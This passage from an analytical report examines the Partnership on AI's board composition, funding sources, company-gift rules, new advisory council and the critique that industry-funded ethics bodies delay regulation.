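If Finlay has a vote, she could decide the outcome whenever companies and nonprofits split nine to nine, although she is the chief executive and the board appoints and pays her. Her vote also makes the rule hard to apply consistently, because the board of early 2021 was equal only if she counted as a nonprofit director, and the board of 2024 only if she did not. The return for 2020 doesn't resolve this, because the Partnership on AI reported ten voting members that year, while ProPublica's summary names eleven directors, none of them Finlay.

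As the board grew, the founding companies' share fell from six of twelve seats in 2017 to six of eighteen in 2024, when Intel, OpenAI and Capital One held the other three company seats. All six founders were still represented in 2024, although PAI had stopped reserving seats for them two years earlier.

### Directors who changed employers or sides

Natarajan has sat on the board for two companies. He joined in 2020 while at Amazon, left around 2022 and returned in July 2024 while at Capital One, which the Partnership on AI had welcomed as a Partner that February. He counted as a company director both times, so his move did not affect the balance. But a bank that mainly uses AI has different interests from a company that sells it, and may have less to lose from guidance aimed at developers.

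OpenAI itself changed category. Smith, who was its head of UK policy and partnerships when she joined the board in 2023, apparently counted as a company director, whereas Amodei had not.

Colclough, formerly of UNI Global Union, returned to PAI as the founder of her own advisory organisation, The Why Not Lab. She describes herself as an advocate for workers, but PAI's announcement did not give the organisation's legal form. She presumably took Covington's place on the nonprofit side, since King and Docktor came from the same companies as the other two departing directors.

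Some directors had ties to both the corporate and nonprofit sides. Graepel held a part-time chair at University College London while working for DeepMind, and Pineau was both an associate professor at McGill University and an executive at Meta. On the nonprofit side, Howard also sat on the board of the software company Autodesk, according to a Partnership on AI biography. Counting directors by their main employer misses these ties, although the ties don't show that any director favoured one side.

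All nine companies on the later team page were Partners in 2025, but at least four of the nine nonprofit directors came from institutions not on the Partner list: the AI Collaborative, Brookings, the University of Pretoria and the Vienna disarmament centre. Partners from outside industry therefore had fewer directors of their own than the equal split suggests.

In 2017 the companies' directors were researchers and technical managers, but of the nine company directors after August 2025, counting Docktor, four worked on policy or responsible AI: Crampton, Docktor, King and Smith. They may be better placed than a research scientist to get their companies to adopt PAI's guidance. But Docktor's job also includes promoting IBM's position on AI policy to governments, so she may have a more direct stake in what PAI recommends than Rossi did.

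## Who pays for PAI, and what protects its independence

Companies supplied 53 percent of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47 percent, according to its annual report for that year. The companies' share of revenue was close to their share of board seats. But companies decide each year whether to renew their gifts, so the rules on how PAI accepts their money matter as much as the amount.

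### Income and spending

The table uses ProPublica's summaries of PAI's Forms 990, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
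| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

PAI took in $17.7 million in its first two years and spent $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row, which used up just over half of what it had saved. It returned to surplus in 2024 because contributions rose 43 percent, to $8.4 million. Contributions made up 93 percent of revenue that year, and most of the rest was rental income.

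PAI's early savings gave it some protection from its donors. At the end of 2018 it had enough to cover almost two years of spending at the 2019 rate, but by the end of 2024 it had enough for only about ten months. Staff pay and benefits made up 69 percent of spending in 2024, so PAI could not make up for a lasting loss of income without cutting jobs. The number of employees it reported had already fallen from 38 in 2020 to 28 in 2024.

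### What companies give

PAI started with multi-year grants from its six founding companies. Neither PAI nor the companies seem to have published the amounts. The MacArthur Foundation's first grant, of $1 million, equaled about 6 percent of contributions in 2017 and 2018, and the founding companies probably provided most of the rest.

Every for-profit Partner makes a yearly contribution, which Knight estimated in 2020 at low to mid six figures. That estimate still looks reasonable. If PAI's revenue in 2025 was about the same as in 2024, companies gave roughly $4.8 million, an average of about $200,000 from each of the roughly two dozen companies on the 2025 Partner list. Apple and Microsoft presumably give much more than a small firm such as Fairly AI.

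PAI's return for 2024 divides its contributions into two amounts, $5,000,000 and $3,378,072. Form 990 sorts contributions into types such as membership dues, government grants and other gifts. It has no separate lines for companies and foundations, so the larger amount did not necessarily come from companies.

Another part of the return gives a better idea of how much PAI depends on large donors. A US charity normally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public. In this calculation, each donor's gifts over five years count only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. The limit doesn't apply to gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities.

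PAI's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the limit was about $701,000 per donor. Gifts above the limit came to $15.0 million, or 45 percent of all contributions. PAI easily passed the test, with public support at 52 percent of total support.

The large donors' real share was higher than 45 percent, because the calculation counts the first $701,000 from each of them as public support. If there were ten of them, they gave 66 percent of contributions. The return does not list them, and they were not all companies. MacArthur and the Ford Foundation probably each gave more than $701,000. If PAI recorded their grants when the foundations approved them, the two account for about $1.2 million of the $15.0 million.

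The average contribution was about $600,000 a year if the six founding companies gave all of the remainder, or about $370,000 if twelve donors did. Losing one of these donors would have cost PAI 4 to 7 percent of its 2024 budget, which is painful but manageable, while losing several at once would have been much more serious.

### The rule on company money

The Partnership on AI treats companies' "primary" funding as general operating support, meaning money for the organisation as a whole. Legally it is a charitable gift, so the company gets no goods or services in return. PAI adopted this rule to keep companies from unduly influencing its agenda or particular programmes.

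Under the rule, a company can't use its yearly contribution to commission a favourable report or to pay only for the projects it likes. The limit on directors' powers also means that a company's director has no say over a project's findings. PAI can spend a company's money on work the company would not have chosen. Several of the companies that give to PAI develop AI models, and in 2025 PAI published a review of how developers document the effects of their models after release. It also published a report that found that transparency efforts largely leave out effects on workers.

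PAI's accounts suggest that it had this freedom. At the end of 2020, donors had placed no restrictions on 89 percent of its net assets.

PAI doesn't define "primary", though, and the word seems to allow companies to give extra money for a specific purpose.

The rule also can't stop a company from leaving. A company that dislikes PAI's direction can decline to renew its gift without giving a reason. It may not need to threaten this, because managers who know who funds the payroll can avoid a subject in advance. If they never start a report on that subject, there would be no drafts to show the company's influence.

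The founding companies' multi-year grants protected PAI's independence better than yearly contributions do. A company that has committed money for three years has less leverage in the first two. PAI could reduce this leverage by asking its largest company donors for longer commitments, and it could let outsiders judge the risk by publishing what each one gives.

No company is publicly known to have threatened to withdraw over something PAI wrote. Baidu's departure shows that a company can leave over money and that PAI can survive losing one, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if Microsoft or Google objected to a report.

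### Foundations as donors and directors

Foundations with people on PAI's board also gave it money. MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists five grants worth $3.3 million. The Ford Foundation's grant records list $1.35 million in grants between December 2020 and July 2025.

| Approved | Foundation | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | $1,000,000 | General operations |
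| 2019 | MacArthur Foundation | $5,000 | Event on AI ethics at a research conference |
| 2020 | MacArthur Foundation | $800,000 | General operations |
| December 2020 | Ford Foundation | $200,000 | Workers' influence on AI |
| 2022 | MacArthur Foundation | $750,000 | General operations |
| October 2022 | Ford Foundation | $250,000 | Workers' influence on AI |
| August 2023 | Ford Foundation | $400,000 | Openness and transparency in AI |
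| October 2024 | Ford Foundation | $250,000 | Workers' influence on AI |
| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | $750,000 | General operations |
| May 2025 | Ford Foundation | $100,000 | Plan for holding developers of open AI models accountable |
| July 2025 | Ford Foundation | $150,000 | Addition to the August 2023 grant |

MacArthur approved more than three-quarters of its funding for PAI while its employee Eric Sears was on PAI's board. But it made another large grant after Sears left, and Ford had given $850,000 before Lori McGlinchey joined the board in 2024. Board seats therefore don't appear to have been a condition of the grants.

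Like companies, MacArthur gave PAI money for general operations, but its last two grants run for about three years each. Ford chose the subjects it paid for. PAI's rule against earmarking applies only to companies, so a foundation can shape the agenda more openly than Microsoft can. This may be good if the foundation pays for work on subjects that companies neglect, such as the treatment of workers, but it still lets a donor influence what PAI studies.

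Companies and nonprofits held equal numbers of seats on the board, but donors held a majority because one of the nonprofits was a foundation that also funded PAI. In January 2017, seven of the twelve directors came from organisations that funded PAI in its first years: the six founding companies and MacArthur. In July 2024, ten of the eighteen came from funders: nine companies and Ford. This count assumes that OpenAI, one of the nine, made the yearly contribution that PAI expects of companies.

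Companies and foundations often want different things, so this majority was not a bloc. A foundation can strengthen the nonprofit side because, like a company, it can threaten to stop giving. The director from the ACLU has the same vote as the one from the Ford Foundation but doesn't represent a large donor.

PAI has been building closer ties with foundations. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a new steering committee on AI and philanthropy, whose eighteen members included McGlinchey and people from the Omidyar Network, the Skoll Foundation and the Surdna Foundation, as well as from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Amazon Web Services. The committee's official purpose was to guide charitable work that uses AI, but it also put PAI in regular contact with possible donors.

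PAI's 2025 report doesn't explain whether it counts money from a company's charitable arm, such as Google.org, as corporate or philanthropic. If PAI counts any such gifts as philanthropic, companies and their affiliates provide more than 53 percent.

In May 2026, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a fund that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are two of the fund's ten founding partners. In the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, McGlinchey, who directs Ford's Technology and Society programme, praised the pooling of money. It is not clear whether McGlinchey had any part in the decision to fund PAI.

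### Other checks

PAI's conflict-of-interest policy covers directors, officers, key employees and members of committees with delegated power. The summary of the policy in the 2024 return doesn't specify whether someone who discloses a financial interest must leave the room or abstain from voting.

PAI provides its financial statements and governing documents on request, and its Forms 990 are online. Its audit committee, chief executive and chief financial officer review each Form 990. These documents show salaries and reserves, but not what a particular company gave or how directors voted.

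Directors are volunteers, so they don't depend on PAI for a living. Among the outside directors in 2024, the only exception was Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, for whom ProPublica lists $5,900 without an explanation. The return lists an average of one hour of work a week for each director. That leaves little time for a director from a company to steer PAI's projects, but also little for one from a nonprofit to notice if something has gone wrong. The staff hold most of the practical power, especially the full-time chief executive, whom the directors appoint.

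PAI added an advisory body, the SAIGE Council, in October 2025. It described the council as an "internal advisor" that would help its work meet the highest standards of independence and rigour. Twenty-two experts had met in Chicago in May to discuss the council's structure and suggest neglected research topics, including AI's effects on the environment and on how children and adults think.

Seven of the council's thirteen initial members worked at universities. Three worked at companies: Joaquin Quiñonero Candela at OpenAI, Abigail Sellen at Microsoft and Sasha Luccioni at Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models. Quiñonero Candela had previously held Facebook's seat on PAI's board. The other three came from the Mozilla Foundation, Data Privacy Brasil and Technēculturǎ.

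The academics could improve PAI's research and point out when it is avoiding a subject. But Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, chairs the council, so the person responsible for PAI's work also leads the discussion of its independence. The council also includes employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies whose influence it might need to question. PAI's announcement doesn't mention any power for the council to publish its advice or delay a report. The council would be a stronger check if its members chose their own chair and could publish their disagreements with PAI.

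### Does a body like PAI weaken regulation?

The academic criticism of company-funded ethics bodies applies even if companies don't dictate their findings. Ochigame argued that companies promote voluntary principles to avoid restrictions on what they sell. On this account, a company pays for a respectable organisation with critics among its members, which publishes sensible voluntary guidance. Legislators conclude that the industry is dealing with the problem, so binding law comes later or is weaker.

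If this is right, PAI's rule on general operating support doesn't address the problem, because the companies would get what they paid for even if every report were honest.

Ochigame's evidence is weakest on the last step of the argument, that PAI weakened regulation. To show this, a researcher would need to find a law that legislators softened or dropped because PAI's guidance existed. The argument is plausible, but Ochigame doesn't document such a case.

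PAI's recent work partly supports the criticism. For 2024, PAI listed citations by the US departments of Labor and State and by three other US agencies, NIST (standards), USAID (aid) and NTIA (telecommunications). Most of the documents citing it were guidance, research plans or reports, which don't bind companies. PAI also published recommendations for making different governments' documentation requirements more compatible. Companies would welcome that because it lowers their costs, though it can also make the requirements easier to enforce.

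On the other hand, PAI doesn't present voluntary guidance as a replacement for law. It lists the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act among the policies it worked on in 2025. When it announced the Humanity AI grant, it said it wanted to assess technologies such as AI agents early enough to "advance precautions and regulations". These are PAI's own descriptions, but an organisation that existed to prevent regulation would have little reason to say it wanted to advance it.

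The case for including companies is that they know how their systems work and only they can change them. A body made up only of critics could write stricter guidance, but it might misjudge what is technically possible and would have to persuade companies from outside. Company money also pays for staff that foundations might not fund at the same level. If PAI had lost 53 percent of its revenue in 2025, it would have had to find new donors or become much smaller.

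The best evidence for this view comes from PAI's Synthetic Media Framework, which sets out voluntary practices for making and sharing AI-generated media. PAI required the framework's supporters to write case studies on how they applied it. By the end of 2024 it had published sixteen, from companies such as Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok and nonprofits such as Thorn and WITNESS. Google contributed one in the final round. PAI then used five of the cases to develop policy recommendations on how to tell audiences that AI has made or altered something.

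The companies here are named and their accounts are public, which makes this much better evidence than Terah Lyons could offer after Access Now resigned in 2020, when she declined to name companies that had taken part in PAI's work on fairness. PAI also made reporting a condition of support, which is a modest form of accountability.

But the companies wrote about their own conduct, and could have described things they were going to do anyway. In PAI's 2024 report, an OpenAI employee called the framework "beneficial" for working out shared problems, but didn't name a product that OpenAI had changed. An independent study could check whether supporters started labelling AI-generated media sooner or more clearly than similar companies that never signed up.
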